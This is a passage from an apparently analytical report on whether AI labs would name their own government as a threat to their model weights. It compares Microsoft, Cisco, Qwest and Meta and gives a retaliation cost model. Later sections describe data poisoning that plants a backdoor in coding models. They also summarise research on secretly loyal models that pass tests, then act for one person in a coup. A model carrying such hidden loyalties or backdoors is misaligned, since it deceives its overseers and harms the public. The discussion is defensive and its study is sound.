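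Cisco's revenue barely changed after the photographs appeared. Cisco (2014) reported that revenue in the quarter ending in July 2014 was 0.5 percent lower than a year earlier. *Cisco's CFO is out as sales nudge forward but profits dip* (Huddleston, 2014) reports revenue of $12.2 billion for the next quarter, a record for that time of year. Telephone companies plan their networks years ahead, so lost orders could have taken longer to affect revenue.

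Cisco therefore probably lost some sales in China because of the NSA, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of the loss. There is no public sign that the US government penalized the company for the letter. Cisco's government revenue fell by only 1 percent in the fall of 2013, despite a federal shutdown, but that was before Chambers wrote to Obama.

### Qwest and the contracts it did not get

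A supplier afraid of retaliation would cite Qwest. On 27 February 2001, its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, and its government liaison, James Payne, went to NSA headquarters to discuss Groundbreaker, a project to modernize the agency's computer systems. A press report reposted in Infowarrior's *Documents* puts the project's value at $100 million. According to court filings, the NSA also made another request at the meeting, which Nacchio thought illegal and repeatedly refused. In July, the NSA gave the contract to other companies.

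The government blacked out every mention of the request in the filings. Nacchio's lawyer said in 2006 that the request concerned surveillance without warrants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*. USA Today reported that year that Qwest, unlike AT&T and Verizon, refused to help the NSA track calling patterns. This may have been a later request, because that program was meant to find terrorists after the attacks of September 2001.

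Whatever the NSA wanted, it apparently asked for Qwest's agreement instead of breaking in or producing a court order. Qwest could close that route by declining, without hardening its systems. The company did not publicly name the agency at the time, and its refusal stayed secret for about five years.

The claim of retaliation emerged from Nacchio's criminal case. In April 2007, a jury convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading for selling shares in spring 2001 while knowing that Qwest's finances were worse than investors believed. He wanted to argue that he had been sincerely optimistic because he expected secret government contracts, and that Qwest lost them because he had refused the NSA.

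The trial judge, Edward Nottingham, allowed only part of this. Nacchio could tell the jury that he went to the meeting to discuss Groundbreaker and left optimistic about NSA revenue. He could not present evidence about what else happened there, according to a filing quoted in ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*. Earlier filings indicate that Nottingham considered the classified defense irrelevant, as Emptywheel's *Did Nacchio Lie, or Just Misunderstand?* (2007) notes, citing the Rocky Mountain News.

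A sensible argument for that ruling is that insider trading depends on what the seller knew when he sold, and a contract that the NSA withheld in July could not affect what Nacchio knew in the spring. The evidence might also have hurt him, since a chief executive who had just refused an important customer had reason to doubt that the contract would arrive. The argument against the ruling is that the jury heard about his optimism but not why it turned out to be wrong.

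A panel of the Tenth Circuit ordered a new trial in March 2008, but the full court restored the conviction in February 2009. Both decisions depended on whether Nottingham was right to exclude a financial expert's testimony, so the appeals did not establish why the NSA chose other contractors either.

Accounts also differ on how much business Qwest lost. The Los Angeles Times reports that the government allegedly withdrew a $200 million contract, while the ABA Journal's *US Had Spy Program Before Sept. 11, Ex-CEO Says* refers to hundreds of millions of dollars in several contracts. Qwest had revenue of roughly $20 billion a year, so even $200 million would have been about 1 percent of it. Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio's trial, defense and conviction* similarly objects that the contracts seem too small to explain Nacchio's confidence in the company.

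A government filing that the court unsealed in October 2007 contradicts Nacchio's claim of retaliation, according to Law360's *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*. But the government had written the filing in February, and Nacchio's lawyers had since replied to it. Emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007) concluded that the reason for the lost contract was unclear, but that nobody seemed to dispute that the NSA had asked for something Qwest judged illegal.

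Proving retaliation would require the NSA's records of how it compared the bids, or testimony from the officials who chose the winner, and neither is public. Nacchio was trying to stay out of prison when he claimed retaliation, and the NSA had its own reasons to deny it. Qwest may have lost because it refused, or because another company made a better offer.

AT&T and Verizon, which reportedly cooperated, were sued over their alleged part in the program, but Congress gave telephone companies retroactive legal protection in 2008. A lawyer advising a supplier in a similar position could conclude that Congress may protect it if it cooperates, but that it may never be able to prove what it lost by refusing.

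### Meta and a network linked to the US military

The three suppliers had received requests from their government or faced reports of spying on their customers. Meta, by contrast, had its platforms misused through ordinary Facebook and Instagram accounts. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (November 2022) describes a network of 39 Facebook accounts, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Its operators posed as locals in countries including Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq and Russia. They praised the US military and criticized Iran, China and Russia, mostly in Arabic, Farsi and Russian.

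The operators had tried to hide their identities, but they posted mainly during American business hours and paid for advertisements in dollars and pounds. Meta said it had found links to "individuals associated with the US military". It did not explain what the links were or say that the military had ordered the operation.

Meta listed the American network first in the report, although it was minor enough to leave out. The network spent about $2,500 on advertising, and most of its posts attracted little or no real engagement. A Russian network in the same report had 1,633 Facebook accounts and spent about $105,000.

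Meta's rules made it easier to disclose an American operation. The company bans coordinated networks of fake accounts, "foreign or domestic", and publishes its removals every quarter, so an American network that broke the rule belonged in a report Meta was already going to publish. Meta had also shared its findings with Graphika, a company that studies online networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, and the two published their own analysis in August. By November, leaving the network out would have looked strange. Anthropic also publishes regular misuse reports, but its September 2026 edition includes no American operations.

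Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising, so it had little military revenue to lose in 2022. The report did not keep it out of defense work. In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies, and in 2025 it announced that it and Anduril were developing headsets for soldiers.

### Where the comparison with AI laboratories fails

The table compares the four cases. The government may have punished a supplier even if no punishment is recorded, because officials can choose another supplier without giving a reason.

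| Company | What it named | What it hardened | Important customers | Evidence of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "Some governments" | Encryption of customers' data | Businesses and governments worldwide | None public; large Pentagon awards followed |
| Cisco | The NSA | Shipping for the most worried customers | Network operators, businesses and governments worldwide | Probably some lost sales in China; no known government penalty |
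| Qwest | The NSA, in filings by its former chief executive | Nothing publicly known; it refused a request | American telephone customers | Lost contracts alleged, cause unproven |
| Meta | People associated with the US military | Removal of the accounts | Advertisers | None public |

Microsoft and Cisco were reassuring customers whose own secrets were at risk. A German manufacturer cares a great deal whether the NSA can read its email, but has less reason to care whether the NSA has a copy of Claude's weights, because that theft would mainly harm Anthropic and would not expose the manufacturer's files. Customer pressure could lead a laboratory to protect conversations with its models, as it led Microsoft to encrypt email, without leading it to protect the weights or name the government that might steal them.

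Laboratories also face less pressure from some foreign markets. Cisco made roughly 40 percent of its sales outside the Americas, and its executives named China as the place where it was losing business because of the NSA. Anthropic does not serve China or Russia, so it has no customers there to lose. It could still lose European governments and companies, particularly if they can switch to a model that runs on their own computers.

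Laboratories also have less public evidence to cite than Microsoft and Cisco did. Neither company had found an intruder in its own systems or products, but both could point to leaked documents that their customers had already read about. No comparable leak has shown an American agency trying to steal a laboratory's weights. A laboratory that named the NSA today would be raising a suspicion of its own, which is harder to justify to customers and easier for officials to resent. It could be as general as Smith, who warned of a threat that "potentially" existed and did not say which government he meant.

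The Pentagon can also replace an AI model much more easily than it could have replaced Windows or the routers in its networks, because it has several laboratories under contract whose models do similar work. Microsoft complained alongside other large companies in 2013, whereas OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted contract terms that Anthropic had refused. Officials responded to the dispute with Anthropic by excluding it from military systems, a harsher response than any that Microsoft or Cisco is known to have faced for complaining about espionage.

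The cases also differ in their proof of motive. Nacchio's evidence was redacted filings and a contract that went to someone else, while Anthropic could quote public statements in which the president and the defense secretary attacked it. One court accepted those statements as evidence of retaliation. A laboratory that officials dropped quietly after a classified request would have evidence more like Nacchio's.

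## Arguments about a supplier's incentives

Neither officials who drop a supplier nor a supplier that stays silent has to give a reason, so a company's motives are hard to infer from its conduct. Lawyers, employees, columnists and security researchers have argued about those motives, many in response to the Anthropic dispute. Few were writing about break-ins, so several of their arguments need further reasoning before they apply to a laboratory's threat model.

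### Contracts buy silence

A company usually avoids offending a customer it hopes to sell to again. Applying this argument to threat models is a reconstruction, because the people who came closest to making it were discussing limits on military AI. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) described how far the administration would go to make technology companies "fall in line". MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation* (2026) reported that engineers and researchers at OpenAI and Google told the California court that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk "harms public debate on the risks and benefits of AI".

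The argument that a laboratory would therefore stay silent about a possible intruder assumes that the laboratory expects valuable work from the government, that officials would treat an accusation as hostile, and that the laboratory would gain little by making one. The Anthropic dispute supports the second assumption, since officials reacted severely to much milder criticism.

However, large contractors spoke up for Anthropic. Microsoft (2026) submitted a brief in its own name on 10 March, six days after Anthropic received the designation letters. TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade associations followed on 16 March. Microsoft's brief evidently did not stop the Pentagon from agreeing on 1 May to clear the company for its classified networks.

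Microsoft had commercial reasons to object to the Pentagon's procurement decision, because it sells computing to Anthropic and buys from it. Opposing that decision is also much less provocative than accusing the NSA of planning a theft. Microsoft's brief shows that a supplier can criticize the Pentagon, but not that a supplier could safely name an American agency as an intruder.

The courts offer critics of the government some protection. Judge Lin wrote in her August judgment that invoking national security is "not a blank check" for punishing them, as quoted in Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*. The D.C. Circuit's later ruling makes that protection uncertain.

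### Contracts raise security against everyone

The second, more hopeful argument comes from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, which puts most laboratories at security level 2 or 3 on RAND's scale. Stopping the most capable states requires level 5. Reaching that level could take five years of research and a huge investment, which companies have too little incentive to make on their own. The piece concludes that government involvement is probably necessary to correct the incentives and supply expertise.

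Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leading laboratories treated security "as an afterthought" and that protecting their secrets from states would take an immense effort.

Neither work claims that an ordinary supply contract would solve the problem, so this step in the argument is again a reconstruction. A contract brings revenue, deadlines and contact with people who have defended secrets before. If the laboratory uses these to build defenses against Chinese intelligence, the defenses will also obstruct criminals, competitors and the NSA.

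The Pentagon pays a laboratory for what the contract requires, but its current rules can leave the training cluster out of those requirements entirely.

Security measures designed with a government's help protect a laboratory less well against that government than against others. If NSA specialists help a laboratory design an isolated network for its weights, they learn the network's layout, its equipment and the procedures for moving data in and out. The network would slow a Chinese team considerably and an American one rather less. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* concedes that government involvement "carries its own risks".

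### The home government is the right partner

Many security researchers think the benefits of this exception outweigh its drawbacks. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the leading laboratories "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". It cites an April 2025 report in which Gladstone AI, a company with ties to the federal government, described attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000. Gladstone AI also warned of back doors in Chinese parts that laboratories could not easily replace, and judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important intellectual property, including model weights.

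Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose a partnership in detail. They worry more about tampering than theft. An intruder might, for example, poison the training data of a coding model so that it writes insecure software whenever it recognizes an American codebase. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such a back door in models of very different sizes.

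Banerjee and Aarne list nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organizations as attackers. The nation-states they describe want to undermine American AI, so the US government is not among them. Banerjee and Aarne instead want the government to help, with teams from the intelligence agencies testing laboratories' defenses by attacking them. They also want a center, run through the Department of Homeland Security, where developers and national security agencies would share warnings.

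One could also argue from Banerjee and Aarne's proposals, though they do not do so themselves, that treating the government as an attacker weakens a laboratory's defenses. A test by intelligence specialists is most useful when they can see how the systems work, so a laboratory that withholds the details because it distrusts them will get a poorer test. A laboratory that declines the government's warnings may also miss a Chinese operation already under way.

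A laboratory can reduce this conflict without refusing help. It could let the government's team attack a copy of its systems that holds worthless weights, then fix the flaws the team found and change the passwords and keys. The agency would still learn something about the design, but it would have no working access afterward.

Banerjee and Aarne also call for many of the relevant controls in their own list. They single out executives as a danger because senior people can often override security rules and might secretly train a model to serve them. Measures against this, like the controls on chief executives in Anthropic's policy, would also hinder an official who worked through an executive. Adopting them would not require accusing the government of anything.

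Their reason for expecting restraint from foreign states, however, does not apply to American agencies. A foreign agency caught attacking an American company risks diplomatic consequences and retaliation, while an American agency would face Congress and the courts, and perhaps only if the laboratory discovered the intrusion and was free to report it.

Distrust can also start with the government. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, notes that a contract normally ends when the customer's requirements change. He argues that using coercion instead risked "undermining the very partnerships the Pentagon needs". A laboratory that has seen a competitor coerced has reason to share less with the government, whatever threats its threat model lists.

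### A government can compel what it wants

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks a laboratory cannot hold out against its own state. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, written just after the February ultimatum, he starts from the premise that law matters only where somebody can enforce it. He then takes up Dario Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

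Thompson reasons that if AI really is that powerful, a company that controls it and sets terms for the military is building a power base that could rival the state. He predicts that no government would tolerate this, so either Anthropic accepts a subservient position and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson does not want Anthropic destroyed, and he accepts that current models are not yet powerful enough to rival the military.

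Others reach a similar conclusion by appealing to democratic principles. In a post that Thompson quotes, Anduril founder Palmer Luckey asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* argues that the nation-state must have a monopoly on the use of force. It contrasts this view with that of policy writer Dean Ball, who saw the Pentagon's conduct as the government encroaching on private life.

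Wiblin, an interviewer who covers AI risk, answers the democratic version of the argument by saying that one can believe elected officials should normally decide and still judge that their decision in a particular case would do serious harm. He does not consider it hypocritical to weigh the process against its result.

Thompson's argument concerns contract terms and does not carry over directly to security. Even if the government can simply order a laboratory to hand over its models, defending them against government theft is not necessarily a waste of money. A laboratory can challenge an order in court, and its customers, employees and elected representatives may hear about it. Anthropic obtained an injunction within a month of Hegseth's ban. If an agency can copy the weights secretly, nobody has the chance to object. Security that prevents secret copying leaves the government its legal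 powers but makes it use them where others can see.

Thompson partly supports this reply. He noted at the time that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings appeared to exceed the defense secretary's legal authority, and he recalled the NSA's "aggressive and creative" interpretations of surveillance law. Legal limits evidently still matter to his account. By November 2026, Anthropic had neither submitted nor been destroyed, though Thompson could answer that the real test will come with more powerful models.

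The argument also assumes the government is a single actor. An agency, a faction or one official might want a model for a purpose that the rest of the government would forbid. They could not use the state's full legal power, and would have even more reason to avoid a public order.

### Officials who seize power with AI

Some researchers ask laboratories to plan for that kind of person. The fullest treatment is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought. Davidson explains its reasoning in a long interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

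A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers or civil servants can refuse. The Forethought report describes three ways advanced AI could remove that obstacle.

- Open loyalty. A head of state or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
- Secret loyalty. Someone with access to training builds a hidden allegiance into a model, which passes its tests and later acts for that person after the military has deployed it.
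- Exclusive access. A few officials or executives keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, weapons development or hacking.

The report recommends that developers write rules against such uses, check their models for secret loyalties, and give several independent parties access to their most capable systems. It also recommends strong information security to stop people from planting secret loyalties and to keep unauthorized users away from models that lack guardrails. It advises governments to increase their oversight of laboratories and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

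Unlike an NSA team breaking in, the dangerous official may already have lawful access and could ask for a more obedient version of the model instead of stealing one. A laboratory that follows the advice would examine special versions built for the government as carefully as it guards its weights. OpenAI's promise not to give the Pentagon a model without safety training addresses part of this problem. Checks on the finished file also matter, because someone could train a corrupted copy elsewhere and substitute it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest cryptographically signing each saved version of a model to reveal such a swap.

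*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that people with privileged or unauthorized access to a laboratory's unreleased AI system could use it against an elected government, or that the system could act against the government itself. Because governments know little about the models that companies run internally, a group with such access could prepare quickly and in secret. The implied remedy is to give officials more information about these models.

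Government oversight helps if the danger is a chief executive, but it also gives a corrupt official another way to gain access to the AI system. The Forethought report proposes dividing access so that no single person in the company or the state controls it. A laboratory could apply the same idea to its Pentagon work by reporting unusual requests to a congressional committee as well as to the department that made them, if secrecy rules allowed it. This approach is easier to adopt than a list of attackers that includes the NSA, because it does not require the laboratory to regard the US government as an enemy.

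### An indispensable supplier

This argument is a reconstruction from the events of early 2026. If the military depends on a laboratory's model, punishing the laboratory hurts the military too, so the laboratory can refuse demands, insist on its own security measures and perhaps speak more freely than a supplier that officials could quickly replace.

Anthropic had some of this power, since the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes the military's continued use of Claude as a sign that officials did not really consider the company a danger. In that sense, the military's dependence on Claude weakened the government's case against the company.

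thezvi observed in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* that OpenAI's agreement gave the Pentagon a replacement for Anthropic, so it could drop Anthropic without disrupting national security too badly. A laboratory's bargaining power depends on its competitors as much as on its own model, and a competitor's agreement can remove that power in one evening.

When a product has no substitute, officials also have a stronger motive to force the supplier to provide it, or to obtain a copy that the supplier cannot withdraw. A customer can stop using a product it barely needs. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Judge Lin made this point about Claude, writing that if the chain of command was the concern, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". The laboratory that is hardest to replace might therefore be the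 freest to name its government as a threat, but also have the most reason to fear it.

### A simple model of naming

These arguments can be set against one another in a small calculation. Let *B* be what a laboratory gains by naming its home government as a possible intruder, *p* the chance that the government retaliates, *C* the contracts it would then lose, and *L* the revenue it would lose from other customers. Naming pays only if

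*B* > *p* × (*C* + *L*)

The figures in this example are invented. Two laboratories each have revenue of $10 billion a year. One earns 1 percent of it from the government, and the other earns 20 percent. Naming would bring either laboratory $50 million in extra sales, mainly from foreign customers who value candor. The chance of retaliation is 20 percent. Retaliation ends all of the laboratory's government contracts and, in the harsher version, also cuts its other revenue by a tenth.

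| Laboratory | Losses if the government retaliates | Expected cost of naming | Naming pays only if the chance of retaliation is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% government revenue, contracts only | $100 million | $20 million | 50% |
| 1% government revenue, other customers too | $1,090 million | $218 million | 4.6% |
| 20% government revenue, contracts only | $2,000 million | $400 million | 2.5% |
| 20% government revenue, other customers too | $2,800 million | $560 million | 1.8% |

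Naming yields a net benefit for the laboratory in only one of the four cases, where it sells little to the government and the government can take away only those sales. If its other customers are also at risk, its expected cost rises almost elevenfold. Anthropic resembles this laboratory because less than 1 percent of its revenue comes from government contracts, so Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings threatened it far more than the loss of its Pentagon agreement did.

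The calculation also weakens the claim that government contracts keep laboratories quiet. In the harsher version, a laboratory with no government revenue would still face an expected cost of $200 million, because officials could frighten a tenth of its customers. Selling 1 percent of its output to the government would raise that only to $218 million. Most of the pressure on such a company comes from the government's influence over other businesses, and declining military work would not remove it. But for a laboratory with 20 percent of its revenue at stake, the contracts are a serious reason to keep quiet.

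Court rulings, bargaining power and joint action by laboratories all affect *p*, the chance of retaliation. If several laboratories published the same warning together, officials would find it harder to punish them all. Suppose this cut the chance of retaliation to 4 percent. The expected cost for the laboratory with 1 percent government revenue would fall to about $44 million, even with other customers at risk, and the benefit of naming would exceed that cost. The other laboratory's expected cost would still be $112 million. Companies do sometimes spread the risk in this way, as in the trade associations' joint brief for Anthropic.

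### Quiet hardening

A laboratory can harden its systems against its own government without announcing it, so it need not weigh the chance of retaliation, only the expense. Stopping a top intelligence service is enormously expensive, but a laboratory that worries about China has reason to pay most of that cost anyway. The relevant cost is therefore the extra spending on measures that matter mainly against its own government, such as holding its own encryption keys and keeping a copy of its logs where government contractors cannot reach it.

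Suppose these extras cost $10 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a theft by anyone by half a percentage point. If a theft would cost the laboratory $4 billion, the extras save an expected $20 million a year. Both laboratories should therefore buy them, and neither should tell the public which government it had in mind. The model thus predicts that a supplier will improve its security quietly.

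The model leaves out whatever a company's leaders value besides revenue. By February 2026, Anthropic faced an explicit threat and still refused the Pentagon's terms. Its leaders may have expected the refusal to appeal to customers and staff, or they may have been willing to lose money over it. Leaders willing to lose money might also name their government in a threat model even when they expected that to reduce revenue.

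### What would count against the model

A clear counterexample would be a laboratory that earned a large share of its revenue from the government, publicly listed an American agency among its likely attackers, and did so alone and without leaked documents to cite. If officials then did not retaliate, the assumed chance of retaliation would also look too high.

It would also count against the model if laboratories with nothing to lose did not mention an American break-in, because that would suggest that fear of retaliation was not the reason for any laboratory's silence. Anthropic's silence before it had any military work is some evidence that fear was not the reason. The company may have thought such a break-in too unlikely to mention.

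The prediction about hardening is more difficult to test, because a laboratory that hardens quietly can publish the same documents as one that does nothing. The prediction would be wrong if suppliers gave up protections that work against their own government, such as by letting an agency hold the keys to their commercial weights after signing a contract. Outsiders would probably learn of this only through an independent audit, a former employee or a lawsuit, which is how the public learned how little control Anthropic had over Claude on classified networks.
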